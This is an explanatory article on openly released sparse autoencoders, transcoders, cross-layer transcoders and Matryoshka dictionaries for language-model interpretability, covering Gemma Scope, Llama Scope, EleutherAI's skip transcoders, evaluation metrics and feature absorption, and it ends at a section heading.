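# Open releases of transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, 2024 to 2026

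## What a sparse dictionary is, and what the first open suites offered in 2024

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, learned by a small auxiliary network, that can be combined a few at a time to approximate a language model's internal activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, use dictionaries because the learned units are often easier to describe than the model's own components. The first large public collections appeared in 2024 and consisted mostly of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn to reproduce their own input. Later releases changed the training task. Transcoders predict a layer's output, cross-layer transcoders let one unit contribute to the outputs of many layers, and Matryoshka training nests small dictionaries inside large ones.

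### Why not read the neurons?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which carry a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream and describe it as a running sum. It begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. In the simplest version, an MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons,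 and there are typically about four times as many neurons as numbers in the stream. All these intermediate numbers are called activations.

Looking at what each neuron responds to mostly fails to explain a model, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

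The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. If each concept is rare, a network can give every concept its own direction and tolerate some overlap, because few concepts are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in tiny networks that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it is unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

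Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one active neuron at a time, but the neurons were still mixed, each responding to more than one feature. They explain this with the example of a single on-off neuron that must help predict four equally common, mutually exclusive outcomes. The average prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.8$ if the neuron fires for only one outcome and $\ln 2\approx 0.7$ if it fires for two, so training on next-token prediction favors the mixed neuron. The remaining option is to train a model in the ordinary way and decompose its activations afterwards.

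### The autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, as did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published a month earlier. The method needs no labels, only a large stock of activations. Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ dimensions, an SAE with $M$ latents ($M$ much larger than $n$) computes

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

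The first equation is the encoder and the second the decoder. A latent is one learned unit of the dictionary. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is its encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which it writes into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to how strongly it fires. (Many papers say "feature" for the latent and also for the concept it is supposed to stand for.) Training minimises

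$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

The 2023 and 2024 versions differ mainly in the activation function $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$. The original choice was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, together with an L1 penalty, the sum of all latent values. L1 penalizes the size of each value as well as the number of active latents, so training pushes every active value towards zero and the reconstruction comes out too small. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so the number of active latents is set in advance and is the same for every token.

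JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for SAEs at Google DeepMind. Each latent $i$ has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty counts the active latents directly, but this count changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for gradient training. The paper instead estimates the slope of the *average* loss from the values that fall in a narrow window around each threshold.

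A small example shows how TopK, JumpReLU and ReLU differ. The activation is $x=(3.1,\,3.9)$, and four latents have decoder directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(-1,0)$. The encoder directions are the same as the decoder directions, and all biases are zero. Encoding multiplies $x$ by each direction and gives 3.1, 3.9, 4.98 and −3.1. TopK with $K=1$ keeps only the third latent, and decoding gives $4.98\times(0.6,0.8)=(2.988,\,3.984)$, a squared error of about 0.02. JumpReLU with every threshold at 4 gives the same result. ReLU removes only the negative value, and the other three latents add up to $(6.088,\,7.884)$, about double the target. An encoder bias of −4 on every latent would set the first two to zero, but it would also reduce the third from 4.98 to 0.98. The reconstruction would then shrink to $(0.588,\,0.784)$, and the squared error would rise to about 16. Training would find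 better weights than these, but a bias that removes weak latents still shrinks the strong ones, which is why Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for a separate threshold.

### How to tell whether a dictionary is any good

Two numbers describe the basic trade-off. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation $\bar{x}$:

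$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than using the average activation. If the average activation in the example were zero, the TopK error would be 0.08% of the baseline for that vector and the biased ReLU error would be 65%. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports an "explained variance" for its dictionaries on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that divides by the squared length of $x$ itself, so subtracting it from 1 does not give an FVU.

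A dictionary can reconstruct most of an activation and still lose the part the model was using. Researchers test for this by replacing the activation with its reconstruction during a run, letting the remaining layers finish, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used this increase in language-model loss as the main fidelity measure for their dictionaries on Google's Gemma 2 models. They found that SAEs on the residual stream increased the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was roughly comparable. They suspect this is because a single attention or MLP layer contributes only a small share of the stream, so even a large error in its output is diluted, whereas an error in the stream itself reaches every later layer.

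A common way to judge the size of a loss increase is to rescale it so that 100% means no damage and 0% means the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scores 98.2% on this scale, but using it raises GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

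The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is stricter than the loss increase because it compares the original model's whole next-token distribution $p$ with the patched model's distribution $q$. It is defined as $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$ and equals zero only if the two agree on every token. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, which a reconstruction error can raise by chance. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, saw the loss fall in some cases when they patched SAEs from a base model into its chat version and measured the loss on users' prompts.

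Automated interpretability scoring uses a second language model to assess whether the latents mean anything, which none of the above shows. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Flash text that activates a latent, with the activation strengths rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and had it write a short explanation. Gemini Flash then predicted the strength on each token from the explanation, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true values. They ran this on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and found only small differences between architectures. One weakness is that Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight measures of SAE quality, uses a simpler variant in which the judge model must pick out the activating passages from a set that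 also contains random ones.

A good interpretability score is weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own concepts. Gao and colleagues point to an earlier case of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where the explanation "fires on *stop*" still scored well because the scoring barely penalized explanations that were too broad. In the Gemini Flash test, an SAE with random weights scored markedly lower than trained ones, but still above zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a harder control, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points, comes close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

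Sparse probing starts with a concept that a person has chosen in advance, such as positive sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues take labelled examples, find the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative cases, and train a linear classifier on those latents alone. With $k=1$, high accuracy means that a single latent tracks the concept, even though the SAE's training used no concept labels. Gao and colleagues did much the same with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, recording the best single latent for each. The method takes little compute, but it assumes that the concepts people think to label are ones the model represents.

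Most work on SAEs optimised L0 against reconstruction error, but a dictionary can do well on both and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both give the example of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every possible activation.

### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Before the summer of 2024, SAE work on larger models mostly covered a single layer, often in a model that outsiders could not run. For example, Gao and colleagues released SAE weights for GPT-2, a small, older model, but released only a viewer of the latents for GPT-4. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Llama Scope, from Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes, followed in October.

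| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers), every layer; three layers each of the 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B | Llama-3.1-8B base, all 32 layers |
| Sites | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream (residual stream only for the 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B) | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream, and a transcoder for each MLP |
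| Latents per dictionary | 16K and 65K throughout the 2B, 16K and 131K throughout the 9B; up to 1M at a few layers | 32K and 128K |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK in training, then converted to JumpReLU |
| Number of dictionaries | More than 400, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels | 256 |

Gemma Scope also included one set of transcoders, for the 2B model only. In Llama Scope, 64 of the 256 dictionaries are transcoders. Llama Scope trained its dictionaries with $K=50$, then replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold that lets through 50 latents *on average*, so that a latent is no longer dropped just because others are more strongly active. It reports that about 10% of a hand-checked sample of latents were uninterpretable.

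Both groups deliberately varied the width of their dictionaries. As a dictionary grows, a broad latent tends to split into several narrow ones, and it was unclear whether a larger dictionary also captures anything new. Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries of six widths for one layer of the 2B model and one layer of the 9B model so that others could study the question. One example from He and colleagues suggests that larger dictionaries do capture something new. Their 128K dictionary has a latent for Brexit alone, while the nearest match in their 32K dictionary covers historical movements in general.

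Publishing the weights is useful mainly because a full suite, unlike one small SAE, takes a great deal of compute and storage to train. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute for Gemma Scope at over 20% of what GPT-3 took to train, and Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk, and keeping a single training run on the 9B model at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second. Few university groups could repeat that. The dictionaries can also be reused on related models. In Google's tests, those trained on the base models reconstructed the activations of the chat versions nearly as well as dictionaries trained on the chat versions themselves, and He and colleagues found no significant degradation outside the last layer. Shared weights also let different groups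 discuss the same latent, and Neuronpedia, a public website, let anyone browse Gemma Scope's latents without running a model.

People who worked with SAEs had four main complaints. First, an SAE on an MLP's output shows what the layer produced but gives no easy way to trace how the layer computed it, which is why both suites included some transcoders. Second, general latents miss cases they should cover. In an illustration from Karvonen and colleagues, a latent for words beginning with S might fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no visible reason. Third, because every layer has its own dictionary, a concept that persists through the model appears as a separate latent in each of many layers. Fourth, results on practical tasks were weak. Simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks in SAEBench and, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), supplied many of the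 same insights as classifiers built on SAE latents.

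## Transcoders: dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation (2024 to early 2025)

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer and let a researcher trace a computation through it latent by latent. Researchers at Anthropic and the developers of an open-source training library had suggested the idea earlier, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda worked out how to trace computations with transcoders and compared them with SAEs in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

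### Why SAE latents are hard to link through an MLP

Researchers can train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output. If a latent in the input SAE that fires on Polish surnames and a latent in the output SAE both fire on the same token, they can remove the surname latent on that prompt and check whether the output latent stops firing. But Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this test doesn't show whether an English surname would also have activated the output latent, or whether the surname latent fires on other prompts without activating the output latent.

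The difficulty comes from the neurons in between. Suppose the surname latent adds 2 to the input of a single ReLU neuron. If the rest of the stream contributes −3, the neuron's input rises from −3 to −1 and its output stays at 0. If the rest contributes −1, the output rises from 0 to 1. If it contributes +1, the output rises from 1 to 3. So the same latent, firing at the same strength, can raise the output by 0, 1 or 2 depending on what else is in the prompt. An SAE latent typically acts through many neurons at once, each with its own nonlinearity.

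In symbols, let $z$ be the earlier latent's activation, $y$ the MLP's output and $z'$ the later latent's activation. A standard estimate of how much the earlier latent contributes to the later one is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}=z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor, the MLP's own slope, changes with the input, so the estimate holds for only one prompt at a time. Averaging it over many prompts gives a general figure, but the average no longer explains any particular prompt.

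### The objective, and the arithmetic it allows

The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues uses the same equations as a ReLU SAE, except that $x$ is now the MLP's input. With $z(x)$ for the latents' activations and $\text{TC}(x)$ for the output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes differences from the real layer's output, and the second is the L1 sparsity penalty used in early SAEs. The trained transcoder is an MLP much wider than the original, but with few units active on any given token.

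Now put a transcoder in place of the MLP at every layer. Latent $i$ in an early layer has decoder direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer has encoder direction $e_j$. Before its ReLU, latent $j$ computes the dot product of $e_j$ with its layer's input, plus a bias. That input is a running sum of everything the earlier layers wrote, and one term in the sum is $z_i d_i$. So the direct contribution of latent $i$ to latent $j$ on the same token is

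$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{varies with the prompt}}\times\underbrace{(d_i\cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed after training}}.$$

The neurons no longer appear in the calculation. For example, suppose the later latent has encoder direction $(0.5,\,1)$ and bias −1.5, and three earlier latents supply everything in the stream.

| Earlier latent | Decoder direction | Fixed factor | Activation, prompt 1 | Contribution, prompt 1 | Activation, prompt 2 | Contribution, prompt 2 |
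|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

On the first prompt, the contributions add up to 3, and the later latent fires at 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. On the second, they add up to 1, and the bias lowers the total to −0.5, so the later latent does not fire. The values in the fixed column are the same for every prompt, so A excites the later latent, C inhibits it, and B has no direct effect on it, however strongly B fires.

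Attention heads add a second route, since they can carry A's output from an earlier token to the current one. A head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and scales the result by an attention score $a$, which depends on the prompt, so the contribution is $a\,z_i\,(e_j\cdot W_{OV}\,d_i)$. For example, A might fire at 2 on the earlier token, with an attention score of 0.5 and a matrix that swaps the two coordinates. Then $d_i=(1,2)$ becomes $(2,1)$, its dot product with $e_j=(0.5,1)$ is 2, and the contribution is $0.5\times2\times2=2$. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention scores as given, so they can trace what a head carried but not why it attended to that token.

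The method uses other approximations too. The model normalizes the stream before each layer, and the method treats this step as multiplication by a constant estimated from the activations. It also assumes that the transcoder copies the layer accurately and that the later latent is active. A large fixed factor indicates only a potential connection, which has no effect on what the model does if the two latents never fire on the same text.

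Dunefsky and colleagues also replace the decoder direction with a token's embedding, the vector the model first assigns to the token. The result, which they call a de-embedding, ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token would directly activate a latent. For one first-layer latent in GPT-2 small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so a researcher could guess without looking at any text that the latent responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

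To find a circuit, the part of the model's computation responsible for a particular behavior, they start from one latent on one prompt and compute how much each earlier latent and attention head contributes to it. They keep the few largest contributors and repeat the calculation for each. The paths merge into a graph, an early form of the attribution graphs that Anthropic built with cross-layer transcoders in 2025.

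### How the first transcoders compared with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters) and two open Pythia research models (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters). Each dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the model's residual stream has dimensions and was trained on 60 million tokens of web text. The training was on a far smaller scale than Gemma Scope's, with each run taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on a single GPU.

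For each dictionary, the team measured L0 and the language model's loss when the dictionary's output replaced the MLP's. The transcoders matched or beat the SAEs on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But the team chose the learning rate by tuning transcoders and used it for both kinds of dictionary. They acknowledge that the SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders with other settings. The results are reasonable evidence that transcoders can match SAEs in fidelity, but weaker evidence that they are better.

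They compared interpretability by hand on 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The two dictionaries had nearly equal L0 (44 and 48) and nearly equal loss. For this test they trained the SAE on the MLP's *input*, so that both encoders received the same vector. The raters saw the texts that activated each latent most, in shuffled order, without knowing which dictionary the latent came from.

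| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 latents from each, the difference between 41 and 38 is not meaningful. The gap is larger among the interpretable latents, where 16 from the SAE fired on a particular token regardless of context, compared with six from the transcoder.

Chlenski posted transcoder weights for all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents per layer, as *gpt2-transcoders* on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The transcoders work less well together than one at a time. Replacing all twelve MLPs with transcoders raised the model's average loss from 3.59 to 4.23 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which is roughly like going from 36 equally likely choices for each token to 69. Keeping the original first and last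 MLPs brought the loss down to 4.06.

### Nine latents interpreted without reading the text

People who have seen the texts that activate a latent tend to find a circuit that fits their guess. To guard against this, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to use circuits alone to work out what each of nine latents from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small responded to. They could see activations, contributions and token positions, but not the tokens. In seven of the nine cases, they also did not let themselves see which first-layer latents were active, because those latents often respond to single tokens and would reveal most of the prompt.

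In one of the two less restricted cases, the latent fired strongly on token 37 of a prompt. The largest contributions from token 37 itself came from first-layer latents whose de-embeddings were all semicolons. Token 36 contributed through a latent for years such as 1973 and 1967, and token 31 through one for an opening parenthesis. Token 35 contributed through a seventh-layer latent, whose strongest fixed connections led back to two first-layer latents for Eastern European and English surnames. Before reading the text, the team guessed that the original latent fires on semicolons inside academic citations. Token 37 was the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

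They count five of the nine predictions as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one failure they predicted "biology" as a subject of study, but the latent fired on scientific subjects in general. In the other they predicted phrases like "with a total estimated", but the latent responded to local context more broadly. They graded themselves, and one success was predicting that a latent would be "largely uninterpretable" apart from occasionally firing on Cyrillic text. Still, they checked their predictions against text that could have contradicted them.

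One of the partial successes also revealed a limit of the transcoders. The team predicted a latent for past-tense synonyms of "to catch" and found one for "caught" alone, mainly as a participle. In the original model, it fired at 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.45 and 9.00. Most of the distinction was lost, so a circuit drawn from these transcoders would describe a less selective latent than the one in the original model. The citation latent also weakened, from about 12 to about 5.

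### The greater-than circuit

The paper's longest example is a task that other researchers had already analyzed neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small prefers two-digit continuations above 37. That earlier work found that the MLP in layer 10 (counting from 0) is responsible for much of this behavior. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form, with starting years from 1700 to 1799, and selected the layer-10 latents whose activations varied most.

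The strongest inputs to those latents came through one attention head in layer 9, from first-layer latents for two-digit numbers. The same pattern appeared in the fixed factors alone, which surprised the team because only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The top few latents each fired on a different range of starting years and raised the probability of later years, which gives a simple, approximate account of how the model compares years.

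To test whether the transcoder described the layer more compactly than the neurons did, the team kept only the $k$ most variable latents or neurons and set the rest to zero. They scored the model by the probability it gave to later years minus the probability it gave to all others. With fewer than 24 units, the latents did better. Adding the 24th latent lowered the score sharply because that latent raised all years about equally. After seeing the drop, the team decided to show results without this latent as well. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer, but a handful of latents recovered most of the performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same.

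### A contrary result on Gemma 2

For the first Gemma Scope release, Lieberum and colleagues trained transcoders on Gemma 2 2B, a newer and larger model, and compared them with SAEs on the MLP outputs. At equal L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than the SAEs did, in layers throughout the model.

They offer four possible explanations without choosing between them. Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer designs (Gemma 2, unlike GPT-2, uses gated MLPs, in which one set of neurons multiplies another). The JumpReLU activation may help SAEs more than transcoders. Google may have made a coding error in its transcoders, or Dunefsky and colleagues may have made one in their SAEs. Finally, other improvements in training may have favored SAEs, since newer SAEs used a technique to prevent dead latents, which never fire, and the earlier comparison did not.

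The last explanation fits the doubts about the first comparison, which trained the SAEs with a learning rate tuned for transcoders. It would also be unsurprising for transcoders to do somewhat worse, because an SAE receives the vector it has to output, while a transcoder has to compute that vector from a different one.

Google adapted its SAE training slightly for transcoders. An SAE's encoder usually starts as the transpose of its decoder, and many SAEs subtract the decoder's bias from their input. Lieberum and colleagues dropped both steps because a transcoder's input and output are different kinds of vector. They also folded the learned scaling of Gemma's normalization step into the MLP's weights before training. Anyone loading the transcoders has to do the same to give them the right input, and the paper includes the code.

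Google published the weights as *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, but they were less convenient to use than the SAEs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they had no recommended sparsity level and no support in the researchers' version of SAELens, a common library for loading dictionaries. The researchers picked a file for each layer by hand, aiming for an L0 near 100. They also wrote that they knew of no public transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama Scope had included some a year earlier. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) later used those Llama Scope transcoders, along with newer sets for the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models.

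### Adding a linear path

In January 2025, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed a change that addressed the fidelity problem. They worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and their paper, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the skip transcoder:

$$\hat{y}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

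The new term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, is the MLP's input multiplied by a matrix and added directly to the predicted output. The decoder and the skip matrix start at zero, and the output bias starts at the average MLP output. Before training, the skip transcoder therefore predicts that average for every token, which gives an FVU of 1.

The linear path should help because each active latent reads only one direction of the input, so a plain transcoder with 32 active latents can respond to small changes in at most 32 directions. The stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. If part of what the MLP does is close to a mild rotation or rescaling of the whole stream, copying that linear map would take at least 768 active latents on every token. The skip matrix can copy it without using any latents, which leaves them free for the parts of the computation that switch on and off. At the 32-fold width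 that Dunefsky and colleagues used, the matrix adds only one sixty-fourth to the number of weights in the encoder and decoder.

Contributions between latents can still be traced with the linear path. An earlier latent's output can pass through the skip matrix of a layer in between and reach a later latent, contributing $z_i\,(e_j\cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)$, where the second factor is still fixed. But the skip matrix is dense and none of its parts has a description, and Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose left interpreting it to later work.

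They trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on the MLPs of Pythia 160M, and SAEs and skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained all three kinds of dictionary to predict the MLP's output, with squared error as the only loss. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), a follow-up by two of the same authors and a third, latents from both kinds of transcoder had higher average interpretability scores than SAE latents. Plain transcoders sometimes reconstructed the output less well than SAEs, and adding the skip connection eliminated that difference without lowering the scores.

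That agrees with Google's finding that plain transcoders lose some fidelity, and it favors transcoders more clearly than Dunefsky and colleagues' hand ratings, which were nearly tied. Some of that advantage could come from where the encoder reads, because Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared transcoders, which read the MLP's input, with SAEs that read its output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their SAE on the MLP's input as well, and found little difference in interpretability.

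The follow-up also gives reasons for caution about average scores. Quirke and colleagues ran automated interpretability scoring on 100 latents from each of four layers, using Llama 3.1 as the judge and passages from each latent's full range of activation strengths. Llama 3.1 had to distinguish passages that activated the latent from those that didn't, and to judge whether a highlighted token activated it. Some latents had a clear meaning only when they fired strongly. For example, one skip-transcoder latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, fired in Python documentation text in the top 70% of its activation range, but in many kinds of context below that.

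Quirke and colleagues tried to remove these weak, unclear activations by forcing every latent to be either 0 or 1. On the token-highlighting test, the binary versions' average scores matched or beat those of ordinary skip transcoders. When they weighted each latent by how often it fires, the binary versions often scored worse, because some of their latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning. In another test they grouped latents by score, with about the same total number of firings in each group, and switched off one group at a time. Nearly every group did about the same damage to the model's predictions, so over most of the range a latent's interpretability score barely predicts how much the model depends on it. The exceptions were two groups with very high scores.

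### The weights EleutherAI released

EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders* collection includes two sets of skip transcoders from January 2025, alongside older SAEs. The first, *skip-transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B-131k*, has about 131,000 latents per layer and was released without documentation. The second, *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*, is for a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the step-by-step answers of its reasoning model R1. These transcoders have 65,536 latents per layer, cover only the first 15 MLPs, and were trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They leave between 1% and 37% of the variance in their layer's output unexplained (FVU of 0.01 to 0.37).

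EleutherAI also published *skip-transcoder-SmolLM2-135M-128x*, which it trained on 1 billion tokens. Later in 2025 it added two more sets for Llama 3.2 1B, *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-skip-transcoder* with the linear path and *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-transcoder-no-skip-sp20* without it. It also added a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, *gpt2-mntss-transcoder-clt-relu-sp8*. Google's second suite, released later, also has transcoders both with and without skip connections for every layer, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

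### What a transcoder leaves out

A transcoder only has to account for what one MLP adds to the residual stream, while an SAE on the stream has to account for everything in it at that point. Suppose an attention head copies a person's name to the last token, the MLPs above don't use it, and the model's output step reads it from the stream and predicts the name. No transcoder latent above the head needs to represent the name, even though it determines the prediction. In a circuit, it would appear as a path from the head to the output, without a latent that a person could label. This is a reason to prefer an SAE on the stream for testing whether a concept is present at a given layer, as in sparse probing.

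The method does not cover attention itself. In the citation example, the circuit shows that heads carried surname and year information to the semicolon, but not how those heads picked out the surname and the year from the other words in the sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest extending transcoders to approximate the step that computes the attention scores.

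## Feature absorption and Matryoshka training (late 2024 to 2025)

Transcoders change what a dictionary predicts, but they are still trained to use few latents, which makes general latents miss cases they should cover. In late 2024 researchers worked out why and proposed Matryoshka training, in which the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own. This prevents most of the misses, but it slightly reduces accuracy and mixes some related concepts together.

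### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, in which a broad latent breaks up into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone looking for the letter would easily find both latents.

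Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks right, but it doesn't fire on certain cases where a more specific latent has taken over its content. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A different latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, and it also writes the "starts with S" direction. A researcher who reads only the texts that activate the S latent sees correct examples and no sign of the gap. A latent for deceptive behavior with the same kind of gap would be a seriously flawed detector.

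### The first-letter test

Measuring absorption requires a concept whose correct answer is known for every token, so Chanin and colleagues chose spelling. Gemma 2 2B reliably names a word's first letter after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For each letter, the researchers trained a linear classifier (a probe) on the residual stream to detect which tokens' activations contain information about that letter. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs of width 16K and 65K.

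None of the SAEs matched the probes. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents rarely fired on wrong tokens but missed many right ones. In the least sparse, they missed few right tokens but often fired on wrong ones.

A missed token isn't necessarily a case of absorption, so the test has several steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best one, and add another as long as it raises the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03. The number of latents found is the measure of splitting.
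2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were zero.
4. Count an absorption if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 (in the model's raw output scores) and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

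The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly.

For "short", the latent that took over from the S latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Zeroing it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant once the team had removed the probe's direction from the latent. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed letter information.

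Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, with no clear pattern by layer. Anyone choosing among the released files therefore faces a tradeoff, because a wider dictionary covers more concepts but its general latents fail to fire on more of the inputs they should.

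The test probably underestimates absorption. It ignores cases where two latents share the absorbed content, or where the general latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the position where the model answers, so zeroing a latent on the original token changes nothing.

The gaps also made the latents less useful for changing the model's behavior. The team tried to make Gemma name a different first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent. With the best SAEs this worked fairly well on average, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. The 16K dictionaries did better than the 65K ones.

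### Why a sparsity penalty causes absorption

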